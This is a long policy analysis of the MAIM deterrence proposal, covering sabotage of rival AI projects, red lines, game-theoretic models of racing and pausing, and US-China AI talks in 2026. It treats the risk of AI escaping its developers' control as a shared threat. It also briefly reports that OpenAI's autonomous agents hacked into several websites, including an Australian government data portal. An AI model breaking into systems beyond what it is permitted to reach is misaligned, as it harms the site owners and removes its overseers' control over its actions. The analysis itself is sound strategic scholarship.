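In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states would stop a rival from gaining dominance through superintelligence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect governments to threaten to sabotage any foreign AI project that might give its owner a monopoly of power. If every such project remains vulnerable to sabotage, no government can count on completing one, and power remains divided. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the Cold War.

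The idea of threatening data centres predates MAIM. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute points to a 2023 *TIME* article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international agreement to halt frontier AI, with members willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. MAIM could start without such an agreement, because each government would be acting in its own defence.

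### From espionage to air strikes

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney break the argument into four steps, assuming that the United States leads in AI. Superintelligence would give the United States a decisive strategic advantage. Chinese leaders who believed this would rather risk war than live under American domination, so they would threaten American AI projects. The United States would rather slow its AI down than fight China. Both countries would therefore hold back, avoiding both war and an all-out race.

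Governments might also turn to sabotage because they feared an accident. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that an AI that escaped its owner's control would threaten everyone. Even America's allies would have cause for alarm if the United States let AI systems design their successors with little supervision. This motive would remain even if superintelligence could never overcome nuclear deterrence.

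Sabotage would begin with espionage and covert interference, then move to open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's IAPS review of the debate, also includes strikes on the energy infrastructure that AI training needs. As a last resort, a government might attack targets that have nothing to do with AI. Starting with mild measures gives the rival a chance to stop and shows the attacker whether stronger ones are necessary.

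Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also propose several measures to make these threats more stable. Governments would discuss which projects would provoke sabotage and how each side would escalate. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few civilians, and would avoid fortifying them. They would let rivals check what their data centres were doing, using verification technology that is still at an early stage. Hendrycks and Khoja think a minimal form of MAIM could work without a treaty but a more stable form would need verification and enforcement.

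Wildeford and Delaney complain that it is unclear whether MAIM is a forecast or a recommendation. A commenter who defended the proposal under their article said it was both, arguing that states can already cripple each other's largest AI projects and have reason to do so, and that they should preserve this mutual vulnerability as the technology changes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also treats mutual threats of sabotage as a possible default, and adds that governments might hold back even if no one attacks.

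The forecast has not come true so far. In April 2025, MIRI asked why governments were not already threatening or sabotaging each other's AI, apart from restricting exports. Mazarr finds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither Washington nor Beijing seems to expect a sudden strategic defeat. MAIM is therefore a prediction about how governments would act if they were much more frightened than they are today.

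### The difference from nuclear deterrence

Both MAD and MAIM depend on mutual vulnerability, but they use it differently.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What provokes the threatened attack | A nuclear attack | A rival's progress towards superintelligence |
| What the attack would do | Punish the rival | Stop the rival's project |
| What has to stay exposed | Cities | AI projects |
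| What has to stay safe | Nuclear forces | The means of spying and sabotage |
| Chance that the attack works | Very high | Uncertain |
| How long it lasts | Decades so far | "Some years", its defenders hope |

Mazarr objects that MAIM makes striking first a policy, whereas peace lasted in the Cold War because neither superpower could gain from doing so. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM differs from Cold War deterrence but think critics overstate the importance of the difference. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which do not depend on Iran attacking first.

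This answers some of the objections. Wildeford and Delaney worry that a state might not know who had attacked it, or might lose the ability to retaliate. But under MAIM, a government that expects someone to sabotage its project has reason not to start it, no matter who the saboteur is. The reader who defended MAIM added that sabotaging a rival's AI project would not generally stop the rival from sabotaging yours.

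But MAIM requires more of a government than MAD does. Under MAD, a government can wait until warheads are on their way, and its caution helps to keep the peace. Under MAIM, it has to attack based on an estimate of what a rival's software will soon be able to do, and if it is too cautious, the rival completes the project. Hendrycks and Khoja call such an attack preemptive, but it would be preventive, because the rival would not yet have the capability.

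### A red line that rivals can see

Deterrence needs a red line, a point that a rival knows it must not cross. Hendrycks suggests drawing it at what he calls an intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AIs do AI research without human help. He thinks a recursion would take months to produce superintelligence, and that rivals could notice the recursion and disrupt it.

MIRI doubts that this line would work. Companies automate research gradually, so a government could cross the line in steps too small to justify an attack. AI coding agents have already taken on a crucial part of this work, and the change didn't happen in any one step. The line also comes very late, because a system that can do ordinary software work by itself may not be far from one that can disable a nuclear arsenal.

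A government could instead forbid models that can automate research, but this would also block much ordinary progress. A company that trains a model to be better at programming will probably also make it better at AI research. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they often find ways to improve it after training.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that red lines do not have to be exact. American generals have said that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Laws use vague words such as "reasonable" and still influence how people behave. Governments could keep explaining what worries them and, if talking failed, communicate it through an early act of sabotage.

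The cyberattack example is weaker than it looks. Everyone notices when a country's power grid fails, and only the country's response is uncertain, but outsiders may see nothing when a company hands more of its research to machines. Vague threats seem more useful against visible actions, such as building a large underground data centre, which the reader who defended MAIM suggested as grounds for sabotage. That line would be clear, but a government could build superintelligence without crossing it.

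### Detecting a project in time

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold makes the fullest case that governments would misread each other's progress. Governments can count chips and data centres, but progress also depends on algorithms, model designs and more efficient use of data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that needed much less money and infrastructure than its American rivals. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them.

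Overestimating or underestimating a rival's progress could be disastrous. American spies might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service and recommend sabotage, or they might miss a new model design that puts China far ahead. They would have to watch many companies at many sites, and a breakthrough might come too quickly for them to understand it. A state that feared sabotage would also have reason to spread false information that understated its progress.

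Even good intelligence could produce many false alarms. Suppose a rival has a one in ten chance of attempting a recursion in a given year, and spies detect 90 per cent of real attempts but raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the years without one. Half of all alarms would then be false. A government might accept those odds for minor interference, but hardly for a missile strike on a nuclear power.

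Spying also creates a problem, because an agent who can measure a rival's progress can probably steal its secrets too. The reader who defended MAIM thought such theft could be useful as a mild form of sabotage, since stealing a model narrows the gap between the two countries.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that poor information and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that governments would spy and worry anyway. But critics can fairly reply that a policy of attacking on suspicion makes bad information more dangerous.

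*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes using the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a government needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat, and needs a believable threat to get inspections. The government could avoid this problem by threatening targets it can already find, such as ordinary data centres or targets outside AI, but its rival would have good reason to resist such blackmail. A threat against any large data centre where inspectors were refused entry might be more acceptable, since the refusal would be easy to see.

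### Making the threat believable

In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that anyone would believe the threat. They argue that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and that neither could trust its intelligence enough to start a war. They add that a state that reached superintelligence before the attack came could probably block it. Mazarr has since restated their case.

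Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are much easier targets. The most advanced work needs very large data centres, which give off so much heat that they are hard to build underground. Most companies have poor security, and a powerful state could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years. The two sides seem to have different targets in mind. Wrecking one leading project would take far fewer attacks than wrecking a whole country's AI industry, although the project might recover by moving to other data centres.

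A state also has to be willing to attack. In 2018 the American government said that it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Wildeford and Delaney therefore think China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. They add that people see training an AI as normal business and bombing a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials learn what superintelligence could do, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. But their comparison with Iran does little to show that a state would attack America, because Iran could not respond to an attack by destroying American cities.

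The worked example of preventive war suggests which threats a rival should believe. Suppose that successful sabotage keeps the two states equal permanently, and that failed sabotage does not stop the shift in power. The most the attacker should be willing to lose then depends on the probability of the shift multiplied by the probability that sabotage works. If both are 50 per cent, the attacker should behave as if the shift had only a 25 per cent chance of happening. Sabotage is then worthwhile if the resulting losses are below about 0.6, an eighth of the state's even share, or below about 2.9 if subjugation would do severe further harm. A covert operation might well keep losses below 0.6, but a missile strike that provoked a war would cause far greater losses. Threats of covert sabotage are therefore much easier to believe than threats of open attack.

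### Whether sabotage would work

Covert sabotage, however, may only slow a project down. Developers watch their training runs closely, and MIRI expects them to notice interference and return to an earlier copy of the model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached, and AI hardware is more varied and more widely spread than those centrifuges were. In the exercises that Abecassis has seen, players acting as the United States and China often sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept making progress, but more slowly. He has not yet seen an exercise in which AI development stopped, even after strikes on data centres.

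Rehman and colleagues also argue, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote in their reply, that a state loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or keeps going until someone destroys it. The threat of sabotage alone therefore gives the state little reason to stop.

The same example, with an even share worth 5 and the whole worth 10, shows how much this matters. Suppose sabotage stops a bid for dominance with probability s, and a state whose bid fails returns to its even share, minus a penalty k. The state should go ahead if

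k < 5(1 − s)/s

If there is no penalty, the state should always go ahead unless sabotage is certain to work. A penalty of about 0.56 is enough to deter it if sabotage works nine times in ten, but if sabotage works only half the time, the penalty has to be 5, which is everything the state has. Sabotage that only causes a delay deters even less, because at the example's discount rate a prize that arrives five years late keeps about 59 per cent of its value.

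This calculation leaves out the danger of losing control of the AI, which makes a bid less attractive, and the fear that a rival will succeed first, which makes it more attractive. MIRI adds that cautious leaders might refuse to risk a huge investment even when the odds favoured them. But it also doubts that either government would accept being second, and thinks fear or ambition could lead them to take unusual risks.

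Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful without stopping every project. A state that tries to protect its data centres must divert money and effort from research. If it also ignores warnings and refuses to negotiate, its rivals learn that it is seeking dominance. And if sabotage mainly targets the riskiest methods, especially automated AI research, the state may choose safer ones. These benefits are reasonable, but much more modest than those of a balance in which no state dares to start a project.

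### Keeping the conflict limited

If sabotage only causes delay, a government that relies on it will be under pressure to add a penalty, by attacking targets outside AI or threatening a wider war. Deterrence theorists call a threat to make an action fail "deterrence by denial", and a threat to respond with harm that would outweigh the benefits of success "deterrence by punishment". MIRI regards punishment as more dangerous, and thinks MAIM would probably have to depend on it. *Against racing to AGI* similarly warns that if developers learn to protect their projects from cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles will be left.

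The leading state could also refuse to cooperate. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States might promise massive retaliation for any attack on its AI, fortify its data centres and hide its progress. They admit this would be risky, but doubt that it is obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules. It would also preserve the chance of an American victory, which some officials may not want to give up. The reader who defended MAIM agreed that a threat of all-out retaliation was plausible, but thought it would be destabilising. The result would resemble Fearon's auction, and China might bid higher than expected if it believed that losing meant permanent subjugation.

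Rehman and colleagues fear that the two governments would grow increasingly paranoid about each other, and warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" (quoted by Mazarr). Arnold adds that each side might strike early because it expected the other to do so. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that governments will face these pressures in any case, and that agreed steps and regular talks would give them more chances to stop. The exercises Abecassis describes offer some support for this, since covert sabotage between the players did not necessarily lead to open war. RAND has begun a separate series of games on when rivals would attack an AI programme, described in *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026).

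Other countries are a harder problem for MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that Russia, whose AI industry is weak, might prefer an outright preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' best models. Threats against Russia's AI projects would do little to restrain it, because it has little AI industry to lose.

### Riding out the transition

RAND's AGI Rideout strategy takes nearly the opposite approach to MAIM. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry hard to destroy, so that an enemy would gain little by attacking it. They also want the country to develop ways to counter an enemy's new AI-enabled weapons as quickly as those weapons appear. The changes that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry inspired their strategy.

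Their strategy is meant to help the United States avoid disaster however AI develops and keep as many choices as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down. In an interview published as RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), they add that governments may behave unpredictably and misunderstand one another if they expect one country to dominate after some threshold, whether or not that threshold exists. The strategy therefore does not require anyone to agree on what counts as AGI.

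Resilience can make an attack less attractive. In the worked example, if resilience cut the chance of successful sabotage to 10 per cent, an attack would not be worthwhile however small the rival's losses, even if the rival was certain that power was about to shift. A rival that also feared subjugation would still attack, but only if its losses were below 0.85.

But a country with safe data centres may look more threatening to its rivals. If Chinese leaders think American superintelligence will be decisive and that they are losing the ability to sabotage it, they may strike before the new defences are ready, or threaten something more valuable than data centres. The proposal to counter new weapons deals with this problem better, provided that China can do the same. If both countries can preserve their nuclear deterrents, neither has to stop the other's AI. Mazarr has suggested combining resilience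 with formal promises not to attack each other's AI, which addresses the rival's fears more directly.

AGI Rideout is therefore most convincing if superintelligence arrives gradually and never becomes decisive, as Mazarr expects. Supporters of MAIM fear a sudden leap that would leave a rival defenceless. If they are right, resilience alone will not remove the motive for war. But states would also be most tempted to cheat on MAIM in that case, and their rivals would have the least time to detect it.

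### How long the balance could last

Hendrycks and Khoja, who support MAIM, hope that it would prevent destabilising AI projects for some years, until governments could replace it with something easier to verify. Sabotage is easier at present because data centres are large and exposed, and security is poor. Better algorithms could reduce the computing power that developers need, and developers could spread the work over many sites or move it underground. Each of these changes would make projects harder to find and sabotage.

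*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* takes a more hopeful view, because governments could improve their ability to watch and sabotage one another. They could also agree to keep advanced AI work in a few large data centres even after this stopped being necessary, but the balance would then depend on an agreement as much as on sabotage.

Small risks would also add up. If there were a 5 per cent chance each year that a false alarm, a missed project or a failed act of sabotage ended the balance, the balance would have about a 77 per cent chance of lasting five years, but only about a 36 per cent chance of lasting twenty.

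MIRI's proposal would draw the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Rivals can see factories and large data centres more easily than automated research, and they could have more time to respond. But this would hold back advanced AI as a whole, including uses that threaten no one. Governments willing to accept that might prefer to agree on limits directly, with sabotage as a penalty for cheating. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to lead towards such an agreement, since wary states are unlikely to accept limits unless they can detect violations and stop them.

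## The view that rivals can agree to share power

In Fearon's theory, two states that trusted each other to keep a bargain would have little reason to fight. Some people think the United States and China could reach such a bargain over superintelligence. Each government would then hold back or give something up because its rival had agreed to do the same, not because it feared sabotage.

If Powell's model is right, the settlement would have to keep each state's share of the benefits close to its share of power. Governments can do this by keeping the distribution of power roughly constant, or by letting it shift and redistributing the benefits to match.

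### What each side would give up

| Settlement | What the states would share | What the leading state would give up | What the trailing state would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on superintelligence | A delay, and protection from an AI that escapes control | The prize it expected to win | Its chance of overtaking the leader |
| Agreed parity | Roughly equal AI capability | Its lead, and some secrecy | Any hope of pulling ahead, and some secrecy |
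| Joint international project | Control of a single superintelligence | Sole control, and its best research | Its independent projects |
| Shared benefits with guaranteed sovereignty | Wealth and technology, with each state free to run its own affairs | Part of its gains, and the power to dictate terms | Its own bid for superintelligence |
| AI cartel | Technical standards and access to markets | The freedom to pass off military AI as civilian | The same freedom |

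A moratorium would keep the balance of power roughly as it is. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe, as well as strong public support. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the statement. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) discusses the statement and reports the American Enterprise Institute's objection that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". That is a good argument against one country stopping alone, but not against both stopping together. Even with a joint ban, though, the race could start again once scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe to build, so the two states would still have to settle who got to build it.

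Agreed parity would let both countries keep developing AI, perhaps under equal limits on chips or on the size of training runs. The leader would have to wait for its rival or help it catch up. The United States currently does the opposite by restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Parity is also hard to define. The Cold War superpowers could count each other's missiles, but the surprise over DeepSeek's R1 showed how badly outsiders can misjudge a country's AI. Organski's theory predicts danger near parity, at least if the rising state is unhappy with its place in the world. An agreement might therefore need to cover trade or Taiwan as well.

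In a joint project, the states would build one superintelligence together and share control of it. This comes closest to Bostrom's idea of a singleton that states create by agreement. The United States proposed something similar for atomic energy in 1946, but wanted to keep its own bombs until international controls were working, and the Soviet Union refused. States planning a joint AI project would have the same argument over who gives up what first. They would also need to stop each other's scientists from taking the research home.

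Smaller arrangements are easier to imagine. Karl Mueller of RAND, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests joint development and exchanges of technology between American and Chinese companies. He adds that even a group of countries that excluded China might reassure Beijing, if Beijing expected America's allies to restrain Washington.

Delaney considered the remaining way to divide the gains, in which one state builds superintelligence and promises to share the wealth and leave the others alone. The Treaty of Tordesillas was similar in some ways, since Portugal accepted a much smaller share of the Americas in exchange for a secure sphere of its own. But a trailing state that accepted Delaney's deal would give up its only means of holding the leader to it. Mueller observes that rewards work best when they are ongoing and depend on good behaviour. The stronger state usually sets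 such conditions for the weaker one, but here they would have to bind the stronger state, which makes a credible commitment much harder.

### An AI cartel

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who study arms control, think a treaty limiting AI itself would probably fail. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are almost impossible to tell apart and it is deeply embedded in both the economy and the armed forces. The software that organises a supply chain can also coordinate a swarm of drones. A government could easily disguise a military project as a civilian one, and inspectors thorough enough to detect this would also see trade secrets and military weaknesses.

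They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable by requiring it to carry verifiable watermarks, run on distinct hardware or follow particular safety protocols. Members could watch for military systems without inspecting every commercial model. Companies would have reasons to join, because governments might pay more for compliant products, help with the cost of compliance, and shut other firms out of valuable markets. Countries outside the cartel would have to accept its rules or lose access.

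The proposal treats AI as a technology that improves weapons, as the internal combustion engine did, rather than as a weapon itself. The proposal could work well for drones and targeting software, but it looks much weaker against superintelligence, because a sufficiently general system could pass every civilian test and still design weapons or plan cyberattacks as soon as its owner asked. A rival could not tell from a label on the military version what the civilian version could do. The cartel might make the years before superintelligence calmer, but it would not by itself prevent a decisive lead.

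### Restraint without limits

Under Mazarr's proposed alternative to MAIM, governments would give up even less. Both countries would continue to develop AI, and each would formally promise not to attack the other's AI projects. The United States would write that promise into its military doctrine and avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it meant to subjugate others. The two governments would also work together on dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

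Mazarr doesn't expect promises to be enough, since the two countries trust each other too little. The United States would therefore gather as much intelligence as it could on foreign AI and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. It would also protect its data centres, power grids and other infrastructure well enough to recover from an attack and retaliate. He compares this ability to a nuclear second strike, and calls the combination of measures "Resilient Equilibrium".

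These measures partly conflict. Mazarr wants the United States to hide and disperse parts of its AI industry, but also to know as much as possible about China's. If China followed the same advice, American intelligence would know less about its industry, and each government would have more reason to imagine the worst. Mueller describes a similar trade-off between protecting a state's AI as well as possible and leaving it exposed to reassure a rival. He prefers measures that avoid this trade-off, such as getting better at identifying who carried out a cyberattack.

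Mazarr's proposal depends heavily on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly. For example, biology and strategic decision-making may be too complex for even a very intelligent AI to master quickly, and manufacturers will still need time to turn discoveries into products. In that case, neither country has to accept limits, because neither will suddenly become defenceless. But if he is wrong, a promise not to attack would require the trailing state to hold back during the last period in which it could act.

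### A danger that both sides share

An AI that escapes its developer's control threatens both the developer and its rival. Roussel and colleagues call this shared threat a public cost. It gives negotiators an advantage that their predecessors in the nuclear arms race mostly lacked, because a country's missiles threaten its enemies, and having more of them can make the country feel safer.

A government that secretly broke an AI moratorium would risk its own survival, whereas cheating on a nuclear treaty gained a government extra weapons, so the moratorium would partly enforce itself. Each side would also benefit if the other's AI were safer, which makes sharing safety methods less of a sacrifice than sharing weapon designs. The difference is one of degree, though, since the superpowers also had a common interest in preventing accidental nuclear war and still built tens of thousands of warheads.

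The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that OpenAI has acknowledged its autonomous agents hacked into several websites, including an Australian government data portal. Mazarr expects a long series of such events, each serious but none large enough to make one country dominant. They could give the US and Chinese governments practice in cooperating before much more is at stake.

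But the fear of losing control of a superintelligence would restrain only governments that share it. A leader who trusted the country's engineers to keep control would see little risk in cheating on a moratorium, and a rival who knew this would hesitate to stop developing AI. Progress in safety research could even weaken a moratorium by making racing look less dangerous.

### A model of racing and pausing

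Roussel and colleagues use game theory to work out how much a state would have to fear losing control before a pause was in its own interest. In their model, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. If the winner keeps control of its AI, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing. If the winner loses control, both states get −C.

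Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a racing winner has a 15 per cent chance of losing control. A state that pauses gives up speed for complete safety. The capability gap, Δ, measures how far ahead the frontrunner is. If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner's chance of winning is

1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where σ measures uncertainty. With no gap, each state has an even chance. As the gap grows, the frontrunner's chance rises towards certainty, and it rises faster when σ is small.

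Let P be a state's own chance of winning when both make the same choice, and s the safety of racing, which is 0.85. The speed gained by racing enters the formulas as B = (1 − s)/σ. If its rival pauses, the state should pause too when

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1

If its rival races, the state should still pause when

C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1

One of the paper's charts sets W at 1 and σ at 0.1. With those settings, if two equally capable states both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of a safe win. If one races instead, its chance of a safe win rises to about 69 per cent, but racing also creates a 12 per cent chance of catastrophe. Racing is no longer worthwhile if the catastrophe would be more than about 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good.

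C must be much higher to justify pausing if the rival is already racing. A state that pauses has an 18 per cent chance of a safe win and still faces a 12 per cent chance of catastrophe, because the rival may lose control of its own system. Racing would raise the state's chance of a safe win to 42.5 per cent and the chance of catastrophe only to 15 per cent. The state should therefore pause only if C is at least 8.9.

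These thresholds create four "strategic worlds". In Preemption, both states race. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to catch up. In Trust, each state pauses if it expects the other to, and races otherwise. In Safe Harmony, both pause. The table applies the paper's formulas to three sizes of lead, with the other settings unchanged.

| Frontrunner's chance of winning | Preemption | Subversion | Trust | Safe Harmony |
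|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | C below 1.6 | never | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| 73% | C below 2.8 | never | 2.8 to 4.3 | above 4.3 |
| 88% | C below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | never | above 3.6 |

A large lead makes the frontrunner more willing to pause, since it will probably win anyway. The laggard becomes the obstacle to a pause, because racing is its best chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues associate Preemption with near-parity, but in this example two exactly equal states can sustain a mutual pause more easily than two states separated by a modest gap.

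### What drives the result

The thresholds fall if losing to a rival is less bad. With W at 0.7, two equal states can sustain a pause once C reaches 0.8 instead of 1.6. The thresholds also fall if the outcome is harder to predict. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2. In practice, σ measures how much luck matters compared with skill and effort. The paper describes it as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but in the formulas one of the states always wins.

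The 15 per cent risk is a bigger problem. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which 38 to 51 per cent of AI researchers gave outcomes this severe at least a 10 per cent chance, but those results are compatible with many other figures. The 15 per cent figure also determines how much speed a state gains by racing. If racing gave the same speed advantage but carried only a 5 per cent risk, two equal states would need a C of about 6.8 to sustain a pause, and each would need a C of about 32 to stop alone.

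Since the loser of a winner-takes-all race gets 0, C measures how much worse leaders think it would be to lose control of AI than to live under a rival's superintelligence. A leader who considered those outcomes about equally bad would have a C near zero and would race. Strong fear of subjugation, which made preventive war more attractive in the earlier example, therefore also makes a moratorium less attractive.

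The model's "moratorium" is also closer to a careful slowdown. If both states pause, one of them still eventually builds superintelligence, with no risk of losing control, and gets the whole prize. The model offers a reason why two rivals might slow down together, but not why they would share power afterwards.

Roussel and colleagues say their model also simplifies by assuming that each government chooses once, acts as a single person and knows how much harm a catastrophe would do to either of them. They expect that more competitors would make a pause harder, and that in a longer game a state would pause only until the next improvement in safety was worth less than getting ahead of its rival. A moratorium might then break down late, just when the danger of preventive war was greatest.

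The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban. It argues that states increasingly fear a loss of control, citing open letters, opinion polls, Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the safety institutes that several governments set up from 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Most of the evidence comes from Western countries, so it gives little indication of how Chinese leaders would weigh the danger.

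### Why a confident leader might refuse

In this model, a confident frontrunner is willing to pause because pausing hardly threatens its lead, but it may reject a settlement that takes the lead away. Suppose a treaty permanently gave each state half of the prize. A frontrunner with an 88 per cent chance of winning and a 15 per cent risk of losing control could expect 0.75 − 0.15C from a race, so it would prefer to race unless C was above about 1.7. If its engineers persuaded it that the risk was only 5 per cent, it would prefer to race unless C was above about 6.7.

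Some deals are still possible. If C is 1, the frontrunner would accept any share above about 60 per cent, and the laggard would accept almost any share, because it would gain little from a dangerous race. Both would benefit from an unequal division that reflected their chances of winning, as Powell's model would suggest. But the laggard would have to accept permanent second place, and the frontrunner would have to keep sharing power after it had won.

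Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve talks on AI, but that an arms control treaty is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### Diplomacy in 2026

So far the United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but not to limit it. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. In September 2026 they held the first AI dialogue under their regular trade consultations, during a round in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the two sides.

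Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports.

The White House's name for these talks, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", is misleading, because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, and the Chinese one simply refers to AI. Washington said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and Beijing said it would be in November.

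The September talks left the details for later. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, predicted that the November round would start by defining a major risk and a serious loss of control. The two sides would then have to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if one side failed to report one. Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

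Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, there would be more cooperation on AI and an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. If they did, their agreement goes well beyond the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons.

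US and Chinese leaders agreed to keep military SI under human control, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that AI should remain under human control, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report. The report also raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. Neither government has explained how it would check that the other was complying.

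It is unclear whether the formal exchange due by November took place. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two governments had set it for 27 November, but by early December neither appeared to have announced that it had been held, postponed or cancelled. The presidents' conversation in Shenzhen might loosely count as an exchange, but it did not produce the definitions and reporting rules that officials had expected to negotiate.

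An incident channel could still be useful. If AI agents from one country accidentally broke into the other's infrastructure, the government responsible would need a quick way to explain that it had not ordered an attack. The channel would address the kind of misunderstanding that worries Kreps, but it would help much less with a commitment problem, because China could receive every warning on time and still fear what the United States would do with superintelligence.

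Meanwhile, the dispute over chips has grown worse. In November the United States introduced new controls to stop smuggling and prevent Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries' data centres. On 4 December a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman warned against a "technological iron curtain", as Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026) reports. Beijing has proposed its own export controls on Chinese AI tools capable of hacking. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

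### Calls for a slowdown, and Washington's response

People inside the AI industry have been warning about the race for several years. In March 2023 more than 30,000 people signed an open letter asking AI labs to stop training the most powerful systems for six months. Two months later the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, although it did not ask anyone to slow down. In the weeks before the September 2026 summit, other prominent people in technology and politics called for stricter regulation.

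On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, one of the three people who proposed MAIM and now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay called "Superintelligence is Arriving". He wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than them in every field. VOA reports that he urged AI researchers to leave the "default path" and build technology that gives people more autonomy. His warning is striking for someone in his position, but vaguer than a call for a coordinated pause. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress who shared the essay, went further and asked Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

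If a company slowed down alone, its competitors would overtake it, just as rival countries would overtake a country that did so. A coordinated slowdown would therefore probably need government support, which the Trump administration has shown little interest in providing. In September, Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen, he called superintelligence "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements", and said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of it.

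Trump said after meeting Xi that it would be positive to have at least minimal safeguards, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. When a reporter asked what that meant, he replied that he and Xi had not discussed definitions.

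## Can a lead in AI become a decisive advantage?

Some people in Washington say that the United States could safely slow its AI development if it were further ahead of China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking several of them how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer from any of them.

A lead in AI is the time before a rival's AI can do what the leader's AI can do today. The advantage it gives depends on how long it is, how fast AI improves, and how long a state takes to turn better AI into weapons, factories and economic output.

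### What a few months are worth

Suppose the leader's output doubles every year, and a rival follows exactly the same path four months behind. The leader's output is always 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, times the rival's, because that is how much it grows in four months. After ten years both economies are about a thousand times larger, but the ratio is still 1.26, and states have held out against much bigger advantages.

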